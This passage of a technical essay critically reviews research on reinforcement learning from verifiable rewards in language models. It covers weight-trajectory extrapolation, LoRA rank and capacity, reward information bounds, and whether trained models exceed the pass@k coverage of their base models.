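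In the abstract, Wei and colleagues go further and claim continued improvement up to step 1,000 from only 50 observed steps, but the results don't support that. All three forecasts are worse than the real models at step 500, and the 8-billion-parameter forecast falls far below that model's accuracy before training. A longer window helps two of the models and hurts the third, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the right window depends on the model. The real runs ended at step 500, so there is no real model at step 1,000 to compare with a forecast.

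Adding more directions to the forecast didn't help. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model at step 500, one direction gave 71.6 percent, five gave 70.6 and ten gave 70.5. This shows that the smaller directions are hard to extrapolate from 75 steps. They could still become important later, because 75 steps is too short to reveal a direction that only begins to matter at step 2,000.

### Straight paths for individual weights

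Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested whether individual weights follow straight paths during training. For each weight that changed, they fitted a line to its value across the checkpoints of a run and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line explains. An R² of 1 means the values lie exactly on the line.

The main run trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model on mathematics. 79 percent of the weights had an R² above 0.7, and the median R² was 0.845. The full comparison has 12 reinforcement learning settings and one supervised fine-tuning setting. The reinforcement learning settings cover models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, three algorithms and several learning rates, and their median R² values range from 0.732 to 0.868.

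To study the models' outputs, Wang and colleagues took a fixed set of answers from the starting model and tracked the log-probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token. These log-probabilities also changed almost linearly. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while the probabilities of routine calculations hardly changed.

Supervised fine-tuning had a much lower median R² of 0.426, but the comparison is not well controlled. The fine-tuning run used a different model and dataset, and its learning rate was 0.001, a thousand times the rate in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

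### Noise as an explanation for straight paths

Wang and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The paths stayed nearly straight when they raised the learning rate tenfold, when they replaced Adam with a simpler optimizer, and when they trained a model that had not been fine-tuned first. They propose that the cause is noise in the reward. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalizes correct steps in failed answers and rewards wrong steps in successful ones. Over many answers, these errors mostly cancel, leaving a push in roughly the same direction, towards patterns that are common in correct answers.

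To test the idea, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the training signal for some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582, then fell as they added more noise. Noise can evidently make paths straighter, but 0.582 is well below every reinforcement learning result, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

They also prove a theorem about the average GRPO gradient g. Writing s for √(p(1−p)), where p is the current success rate, the theorem states

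‖g − (p/s) v‖ ≤ (1/s)(‖K‖ + 2κ)‖δ‖ + (2CL/s)‖δ‖²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- v is the average direction that makes the starting model's correct answers more probable, and it stays fixed throughout training.
- δ is the distance and direction the weights have moved since the start.
- K measures how much the directions for different correct answers vary.
- κ measures how quickly those directions change as the weights move.
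- L is the largest size any of them can have, and C is a constant that reflects curvature.

At the start of training, δ is zero and the gradient points exactly along v. As the model moves away, the possible error grows in proportion to the distance and then to its square, so the theorem guarantees a straight path only near the starting model. The factor p/s also changes the speed, rising from 0.5 at a success rate of 20 percent to 2 at 80 percent and almost 10 at 99 percent.

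The theorem also does not fit well with the explanation based on noise. It describes the average gradient, in which noise has already cancelled, and its error term grows with K, which is large when different answers push the weights in very different directions. It leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and Adam, and it assumes a fixed set of problems. Wang and colleagues say the theorem's main assumption may fail in extremely long training.

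### What an aimless path would look like

Random movement can also look like smooth movement in one dominant direction, which makes that pattern less surprising. If every update moved the weights a fixed distance in a new random direction, each step would be almost exactly perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because there are millions of weights. The weights' positions at two points in training would then share only the steps taken up to the earlier point.

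Applying RELEX's decomposition to this random walk gives a dominant direction that accounts for about 81 percent of the total squared size. Progress along it follows the first quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. The walk has no preferred direction, but the decomposition finds one afterwards because nearby checkpoints share most of their history.

The table compares this calculation with measurements by Wei and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For the last four rows, they extrapolated from the first 75 steps and compared the forecast with the real weights. A similarity of 1 means the forecast and the real update point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

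| Measurement | Real training | Random walk | Perfectly straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction's share of the top five | 81.4% (one matrix) | 84.5% | 100% |
| R² of movement along the first direction | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 | 1 |
| Similarity of forecast and reality, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Similarity of forecast and reality, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Size of forecast relative to reality, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1 |
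| Size of forecast relative to reality, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 1 |

By most of these measures, the real path is no straighter than a random walk. The exception is R², which is 0.98 for the real path, though a random walk alone gives 0.96. A steady drift would have to account for about 30 percent of the squared distance at the end of the run to produce that difference. This suggests a moderate drift, while the other measures suggest less.

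The single-weight results of Wang and colleagues are much better evidence of drift. A single coordinate of a random walk has a typical R² of about 0.44 against time, however long the walk, and about a quarter of coordinates exceed 0.7. The fine-tuning run almost exactly matches these figures, with a median of 0.426 and 26 percent of weights above 0.7. But in the reinforcement learning runs, 70 to 82 percent of weights exceed 0.7.

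BF16 rounding could raise these figures slightly, since a weight whose stored value jumps once, exactly halfway through a run, has an R² of 0.75. But if the jumps came at random times, only about a quarter of the weights that jump once would exceed 0.7. Excluding weights that never changed also skews the sample towards those that moved furthest. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the results.

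### Why a longer run might look straighter

A weak but steady drift could explain why RELEX's forecasts improve accuracy as much as they do despite resembling the real weights so little. Wang and colleagues report that individual gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of training. Suppose each update has length 1, with a component of 0.03 along the main direction and the rest in random directions. The drift then grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random part grows with the square root of that number.

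| Updates | Distance along the main direction | Distance from random movement |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 15 | 22 |
| 1,100 | 33 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 100 |

A forecast from step 75 to step 500 multiplies both the drift and the random movement by about 6.7. This gives the correct drift of 15, but it turns 8.7 units of random movement into 58, when the real run would have only 22. The forecast is therefore much too large and points mostly in the wrong direction, yet it contains as much useful change as the real model. Random changes spread over millions of weights may do little harm until they become very large. Forecasts from step 50 to step 1,000 multiply the random movement by 20, which would explain why they fail.

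Wei and colleagues instead attribute RELEX's success to removing noise. RELEX may well remove some noise within the observed window, since it gave 71.6 percent at step 500, compared with 70.7 percent from extrapolating the raw weights. But a forecast 2.7 times as large as the real update still contains a lot of movement that didn't occur in the real run.

If the drift keeps its direction, the path of the weights should look straighter in longer runs, and the main direction should account for a growing share of the change. This is the best argument for expecting the path to stay simple in long training. But it holds only if the direction persists, and the calculation doesn't show whether it does over thousands of updates.

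### Evidence that the direction changes

Wang and colleagues found that extrapolation works only over a limited distance. When they extended the line from the starting model through step 300, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked at a forecast for about step 900 and then fell. They attribute the decline to small errors in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with distance. A real change of direction during training would produce the same curve, so the decline alone is not enough to identify the cause.

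Their solution, periodic re-grounding, alternates between training and extrapolation. In one schedule, they trained for 20 steps, moved the weights 100 steps further along the line, then repeated the cycle. After 180 real training steps, the model was more than 38 percent accurate on AIME 2024, a level that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach. Another schedule alternated 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated steps. With a budget of 1,200 real steps, it reached 41.2 percent accuracy, compared with 38.3 percent for ordinary training.

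These results show that the local direction is useful at many points in a run, but not that it stays the same. The method measures the direction again in every cycle, so it would work just as well on a gently curving path as on a straight one.

Late in training, the weights can stop changing linearly. Wang and colleagues saw this happen near entropy collapse, the point at which a model puts so much probability on one next token that its answers hardly vary. They don't know whether the collapse causes the loss of linearity or the loss of linearity is an early warning of collapse. Extrapolating the model's outputs from earlier checkpoints scored 44.6 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 41.9 percent for the actual late training. In that run, at least, the later steps didn't just continue the earlier linear trend.

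Researchers also disagree about whether the path is straight. According to Wei and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the rank-1 part need not evolve linearly, and train a predictor on LoRA runs to follow a curved path.

A direct test would compare the weight changes from two separate stretches of a long run, such as steps 1,000 to 2,000 and steps 9,000 to 10,000. If the drift in the example above kept its direction, their similarity would be about 0.47. If the drift had changed to an unrelated direction, or if there were no drift, the similarity would be close to zero. A decomposition of the whole run can't replace this test because it would find a smooth main direction in all of these cases.

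None of these studies reports such a comparison, and none clearly covers several thousand steps. The RELEX runs stopped at 500 steps, and the longest training budget that Wang and colleagues state is 1,200. They tested different tasks but trained each model on only one. They expect a changing mixture of problems to produce a path of straight sections joined by bends. If a model moved in one direction while learning mathematics and then equally far in a perpendicular direction while learning to code, a straight line from start to finish would be 45 degrees from both directions.

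Resetting the reference model, as DeepSeek did every 400 updates, could also make the weights change direction, because each reset temporarily removes the pull of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, while Wei and colleagues used a weak one and don't mention resets.

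## Training only a small part of the parameters

A researcher can freeze most of a model, train the rest by reinforcement learning, and compare the result with full training. This tests how few trainable parameters are enough to match full training, but it doesn't show how many weights change when all of them are trainable, which is what the sparsity studies count. A small adapter might match a long run that changed every stored weight, because many of those changes could be unnecessary.

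If training only a small set of parameters matches full training for the first few hundred updates of a long run but then does worse, later training may need weight changes that the restriction prevents.

### Retraining the weights that had changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained all of a model's weights and recorded which ones had changed by the end. They then repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of updates, but blocked the gradients of every weight that had not changed in the first run. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

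The restricted models performed at least as well as the fully trained ones. The restricted PRIME model solved 72.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.8 percent after full training, and the restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 40.3 percent. The MATH-500 difference is only 12 problems, from one pair of runs, so it is better evidence that the restriction did no harm than that it helped.

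The weights were also similar. At a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0 percent of them matched between the two DPO models and 90.5 percent between the two PRIME models. Most of these matches were guaranteed, because the frozen weights had the same values in both models. If PRIME's list held about 20 percent of the weights, as in the run whose checkpoints Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, then only about half of the trainable weights matched.

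All the weights matched to within 0.0001, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as a sign that the models are nearly identical. But at the learning rate they used, 0.0000005, Adam needs about 200 updates in one direction, or 40,000 in random directions, to move a weight by 0.0001. Even the starting model, before this training, might come close to passing the same test, and they don't report that comparison.

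Rounding helps explain why the restricted runs succeed. A weight that isn't on the list had the same BF16 value at the end of the full run as at the start, and usually kept that value throughout, so freezing it hardly affects what the model computes. The list would grow in a longer run, so a list made from a finished run can't show which weights would need to change in further training.

Mukherjee and colleagues don't say how many updates these runs took. The PRIME run made 15 passes over two collections of math problems in batches of 64. If it used the full standard training set from each collection, it went through about 3,500 batches, which would make it much longer than most runs in this literature.

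### Choosing the weights in advance

Zhu and colleagues used only the starting model to choose which weights to train. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model on mathematics and compared several selections of weights after 320 and 500 rounds (1,280 and 2,000 updates). The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. "Principal" weights are those that training avoids, according to the Three-Gate Theory.

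| Weights trained | Share of weights in linear layers | After 320 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Zhu and colleagues recommend training only the weights that are non-principal or small. After 500 rounds, this selection came within 0.2 points of full training, and the model's KL divergence from the starting model rose at nearly the same pace as in full training. Between 320 and 500 rounds, the gap to full training narrowed for every selection except small weights alone, where it grew by less than 0.1 points.

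A random selection of the same size scored only 1.5 points lower than the recommended one. Nearly all of that difference comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the random selection scored 34.7 percent and the recommended one 40.3 percent. The two tied on MATH-500, and the random selection was slightly ahead on another competition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a quarter of these weights can stay frozen for 2,000 updates, but weak evidence that it matters which quarter.

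Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, which Zhu and colleagues see as support for the theory. Rounding could also explain this result. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding makes the stored values of large weights slow to change, so a model that trains only those weights will hardly change at first. This handicap should shrink in a longer run, as more of the large weights move far enough to round to a new value.

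### LoRA at rank 1

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than any of these selections. The matrix that it adds to each frozen weight matrix W is the product of two small ones:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank of the adapter, B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters.

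The most influential evidence that low-rank adapters can match full training is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, using many learning rates. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs.

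They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. With the best learning rate for each setting, models trained with adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same pace as models trained in full. They also scored similarly on AIME problems outside the training set. In both cases, answers grew longer as the models learned to check their work and backtrack.

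LoRA's performance depended heavily on the learning rate and on which layers had adapters. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full training, so a study that reuses the settings of full training could easily underestimate LoRA. Adapters worked well only if they covered the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with a similar number of parameters.

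The success of rank-1 adapters doesn't imply that the weights follow a straight path, because B and A can both change direction during training. It also differs from the result of Cai and colleagues, who extracted the rank-1 part of a finished full update, whereas LoRA training can optimize a rank-1 change to work well on its own.

### Counting the information in the rewards

Thinking Machines Lab expected low ranks to work because a reward carries little information. Supervised training gives the model information with every token of the example text, while ordinary policy-gradient training gives it only a score for each answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

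The argument can be made precise. For one answer, the gradient is the product of two parts: the direction that makes the answer more probable, and the answer's advantage. Given the model and its training history, the direction doesn't depend on what the checker rewards. All new information about the checker must therefore come through the advantage. If the score is simply right or wrong, that is at most one bit per answer. More exactly, for a success rate p, it is at most

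H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent, 0.47 when it is 10 percent and 0.08 when it is 99 percent.

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the adapter a capacity of about 6 million bits. The table compares this capacity with the rewards in three runs. The last is an illustrative long run with 3,000 steps, 256 problems per step and 16 answers per problem.

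| Run | Scored answers (maximum bits) | Share of a 6-million-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, MATH | 320,000 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 89% |
| Illustrative long run | 12.3 million | 205% |

Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but hasn't tested this. R1-Zero is also a far larger model than Llama-3.1-8B, so a rank-1 adapter for it would have much more capacity than the table's figure assumed.

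In the illustrative run, the rewards could carry up to 12.3 million bits of information, which is about twice what a rank-1 adapter can hold but would fit in a rank-3 adapter. If the model solved 10 percent of its attempts, the maximum would fall to 5.8 million bits, which would just fit in a rank-1 adapter.

Repeating problems lowers the limit much further. Suppose a run uses 10,000 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The answer key contains only about 100,000 bits, and it determines every reward in the run. Once the checker has marked an answer correct, its verdicts on later attempts at the same problem add no information, so by this count training longer on the same problems adds very little.

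This also shows a weakness in the argument, since knowing the answer key wouldn't make a model good at new problems. The model has to learn which ways of reasoning tend to work, partly by generating and comparing its own answers. The amount of information about the checker is a poor measure of how much the weights must store for those skills. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is also uncertain, because it comes from long training on artificial datasets designed to measure memorization. Adapters trained by reinforcement learning may store less.

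The information limit also doesn't constrain how many weights full training will change, because a single bit could determine whether every weight in a model shifts.

### Adapters that start from the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues accept that low-rank adapters (LoRA) can match full training, "at least in the short run". They think LoRA works because a small adapter can approximate updates that mostly avoid the principal directions.

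They tested this by comparing LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts A and B from the largest singular components of W and freezes the rest, so it begins by training the principal directions. They used ranks 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, then repeated the comparison at rank 64 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run lasted 200 rounds.

PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and at higher learning rates its accuracy often collapsed early. Zhu and colleagues conclude that forcing reinforcement learning into the principal directions makes it unstable. (They present this as a disagreement with Thinking Machines Lab, which had listed PiSSA only as an open question.)

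Step size is another possible cause of PiSSA's collapse. LoRA's B starts at zero, whereas PiSSA's A and B both start with values from the largest parts of W, so the same learning rate can produce a much larger first change in the weights with PiSSA. Zhu and colleagues could separate the two explanations by choosing learning rates that give both methods the same size of update. If PiSSA still collapsed, the direction of the update would be the more likely cause. The runs were also too short to test whether LoRA falls behind in longer training.

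### Why adapters with higher ranks can fail

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that a higher rank can hurt, so capacity is not the only limit. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems. Each update used 8 problems with 8 answers each, so one pass took 674 updates. The last column measures how many directions the learned change was effectively spread across.

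| LoRA rank | Trained parameters | Accuracy | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% | 4.7 |
| 32 | 87 million | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% | 18.0 |

Full training reached 77.3 percent with the same random seed, so the low ranks did about as well. The differences among the successful runs mean little, because full training varied from 64 to 78 percent across three seeds. The failure at rank 128 and above is far too large to be variation between seeds. A second seed gave almost the same results at ranks 64 and 256, though Kazakov and Javat didn't repeat rank 128.

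The factor of 1/r in LoRA's formula prevents larger adapters from taking larger steps, at least at first, which weakens one obvious explanation. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab points out that each piece has the same expected change in the first update, so the average change doesn't grow with the rank. In its supervised runs, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

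The learning rate could still have caused the collapse in another way. Kazakov and Javat used a rate of 0.00001 for every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could change where training fails. Thinking Machines Lab did tune the rate for each setting and, according to Kazakov and Javat, saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model.

The failed runs may have learned too slowly. Kazakov and Javat show training curves for runs with four times as many answers per update, in which the adapters of rank 64 and above performed near the minimum throughout. Damage from large steps would probably look more like another of their experiments, in which a different type of adapter, trained at a constant learning rate, improved until about step 200 and then collapsed by step 280.

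The results with larger batches are also consistent with higher ranks learning slowly at first. Kazakov and Javat always made one pass over the problems, so doubling the batch size halved the number of updates to 337. The score at rank 64 then fell from 73.1 to 8.7 percent, while the score at rank 8 fell from 78.1 to 64.0 percent. If higher ranks just take longer to start improving, some of the failed adapters might have succeeded in a longer run.

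One possible cause is the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The factor α/r also scales the gradients of A and B, making them 32 times smaller at rank 256 than at rank 8, other things being equal. Adam normally cancels such differences, but it can't do so fully once the gradients are close in size to the constant. Larger batches would make the problem worse because averaging over more answers shrinks the gradient by reducing its noise. Nobody has tested this explanation in these runs, but lowering the constant or raising the learning rate at ranks 128 and 256 would be an easy test.

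Kazakov and Javat instead emphasise the structure of the adapter. They report that DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, doesn't collapse, but they tested it only up to rank 64, where ordinary LoRA also worked at the main batch size. Their measurements show that the effective number of directions doesn't explain ordinary LoRA's failure, since rank 256 used more directions than rank 64, and rank 128 used fewer.

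### Longer runs and broader tasks

Kazakov and Javat also trained on 10,000 problems of 35 types from Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. This would take about 1,250 updates at their usual batch size, and it is a longer and broader test than their mathematics runs. On separate test puzzles, a rank-8 LoRA adapter scored 11.8 percent, well below the fully trained model's 19.1 percent.

The adapter had more than enough capacity if the information argument is right. The run produced only 80,000 scores at 8 answers per problem, while a rank-8 adapter for this model has 22 million parameters. Either the argument leaves out something that a broad set of tasks requires, or LoRA had a different disadvantage. The learning rate may again explain the result, because Kazakov and Javat don't list separate rates for LoRA and full training, and the best rates may differ tenfold. The puzzle result also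 comes from a single seed.

LoRA did better in another comparison from the same study. After training on the hard mathematics problems, a rank-16 adapter solved 9.95 percent of recent AIME problems, averaged over 32 attempts, while the fully trained model solved 1.35 percent. The test has only 60 problems, but a gap this large suggests that full training damaged the model in a way that LoRA did not. Freezing most of the model could therefore prevent similar damage in longer runs, while also limiting what the model can learn.

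Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiments suggest how to recognise a capacity limit in a long reinforcement learning run. Adapters of every rank followed nearly the same learning curve at first, but the lower ranks later began to learn more slowly, at a point that depended on their rank. A researcher could look for the same pattern by training the full model and adapters of ranks 1, 8 and 64, each for several thousand updates on a broad mixture of tasks, and tuning the learning rate for each. If rank 1 fell behind the full model first and rank 8 later, longer training would probably need more directions of change. If all the adapters fell behind at the same point, their capacity would be an unlikely cause.

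## Testing whether trained models stay within what the starting model can solve

Researchers test whether a trained model can do things its starting model couldn't by giving both models many attempts at the same problems. If the starting model eventually solves everything the trained model solves, reinforcement learning has probably made existing abilities more reliable. The trained model may have learned something new if it solves problems that the starting model never does.

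The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples (pass@256) is about 92 percent. At 0.1 percent per attempt, pass@256 is about 23 percent. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may therefore still be able to solve it occasionally. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 256 straight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2 percent per attempt.

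Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number of correct ones, c. The standard unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 1 of 4 answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 50 percent.

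A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples. Coverage can shrink while accuracy improves. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which the starting model solves in 10 percent and 1 percent of attempts. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to 0.1 percent. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, but average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 96 to 61 percent. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it needs about ten times as many attempts on average.

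### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in many released models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used six mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 samples per problem. They also tested models trained for coding and for mathematics problems with images.

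The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, only the starting model solved four of the problems, and only the trained model solved one other.

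Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. The trained model's less varied answers explain only part of this result. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the starting model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

Distillation, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the original model's at every k tested. DeepSeek had made the distilled model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much stronger model R1. A model of this size can therefore gain coverage by learning from solutions it would rarely write itself. Many reinforcement learning runs, including ProRL, start from distilled models, so their starting coverage already includes the gain from distillation.

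Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the two kinds of training more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO. With 256 samples per problem, fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher with one attempt (41 percent against 36) but lower with 256 (55 percent against 67).

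### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong, and this matters more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of solving a given problem within 1,024 attempts. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied answers will solve more problems by luck.

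Reinforcement learning reduces this variety. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per problem and calculated the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when all 32 agree. Training lowered the entropy in every model they compared, including from 1.61 to 0.61 in the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model. A trained model could therefore lose coverage partly because it makes fewer lucky guesses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B can catch up with the DAPO model trained from it on pass@k, but the DAPO model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024.

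Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, even though the checker tests only the final answer. Suppose 20 percent of the answers to a problem contain correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right result 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 percent. In a large group of answers, the average advantage is then about 1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning. The proof treats one problem at a time, so it doesn't rule out harm to other problems, and it doesn't cover cases where correct reasoning never appears in the samples.

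The stricter measure is also vulnerable to errors, in this case the judge's. If the judge wrongly accepts just one of 1,024 faulty solutions, the problem counts as solved, so its errors build up with k as lucky guesses do. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's reliability by hand, but even a low error rate could matter with this many samples.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they examined problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The starting model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The starting model's coverage is clearly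 not all luck, but six AIME problems are too few to determine how much of it is.

Coding is a better check because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross in coding too. Wu and colleagues' coding evidence is weaker. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model Skywork-OR1 gained 5 problems and lost 7 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, but gained none and lost 31 on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the lost coverage in mathematics.

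### Coverage as training continues

To see how coverage changes during a run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection, and on MATH500. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
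|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on new problems rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while coverage fell mostly after that. Between steps 300 and 450, accuracy rose by 1.2 points and coverage fell by 2.7 points. If this continued, a run of several thousand steps would lose a lot of coverage for little gain in accuracy.

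The run is a poor guide to training on that scale, though, because it repeated its problems so often. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, the model went through the training set about 29 times. In the last 150 steps, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the training problems but hardly improved on new ones, which suggests overfitting. A long run on a broader set of problems might lose less coverage. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could let a model solve problems that its starting model can't. Among the released models they tested, they report the training length only for CodeR1, a coding model trained for 832 steps.

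Wu and colleagues also saw losses grow during a 300-step DAPO run from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model. They compared results problem by problem to count gains and losses separately. On OlympiadBench's 675 problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0 to 79.7 percent.

Chance also moves problems in and out of a model's coverage. If a model has a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so two tests of the same model would often give different results. On average, this noise produces as many gains as losses. It could explain the 16 gains and 23 losses that Wu and colleagues report for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, but it is very unlikely to explain 5 gains and 61 losses, or ProRL-v2's 48 gains and 175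 losses.

### Answers that the model never samples

A common explanation for these limits is that reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never produces. On this view, training can shift probability among answers in the model's support, the set of answers it gives a probability above zero, but can't add answers to that set.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, and the model learns nothing from the problem when every answer in the group is wrong. With a success rate of 0.1 percent and groups of 16 answers, a group has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a correct one. If the success rate doesn't change, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is about 15 percent after training on the problem 10 times and about 62 percent after 60 times. Longer training therefore gives the model more opportunities to find rare solutions.

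Taken literally, the support argument fails. Language models use a softmax function to turn a score z for each possible next token into a probability:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every answer of finite length. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the starting model's support therefore already includes every correct solution. The real limit is that many solutions are too improbable for anyone to sample. (Testing can create true zeros, however. Both Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues used a setting called top-p, which here keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. Some solutions could then never appear, however many answers they drew.)

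Wu and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of the training can't reduce coverage. Suppose training could adjust each problem separately, by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and rescaling the total to 1. For a factor e^β, with β at or above zero, a success rate of c would become

e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

which is never below c. With a factor of 100, a success rate of 0.1 percent would become 9.1 percent, and pass@256 would rise from 23 percent to almost 100.

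Real training must therefore lose coverage because of something the idealized version leaves out. Possible causes include the limited number of samples and the use of a single set of weights for every problem, which means an update for one problem also changes the answers to others. These side effects can also help, which is another objection to the support argument. A model that learns to check its calculations on problems it can already solve may begin to solve others for which it has never earned a reward.

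### When each step becomes more reliable

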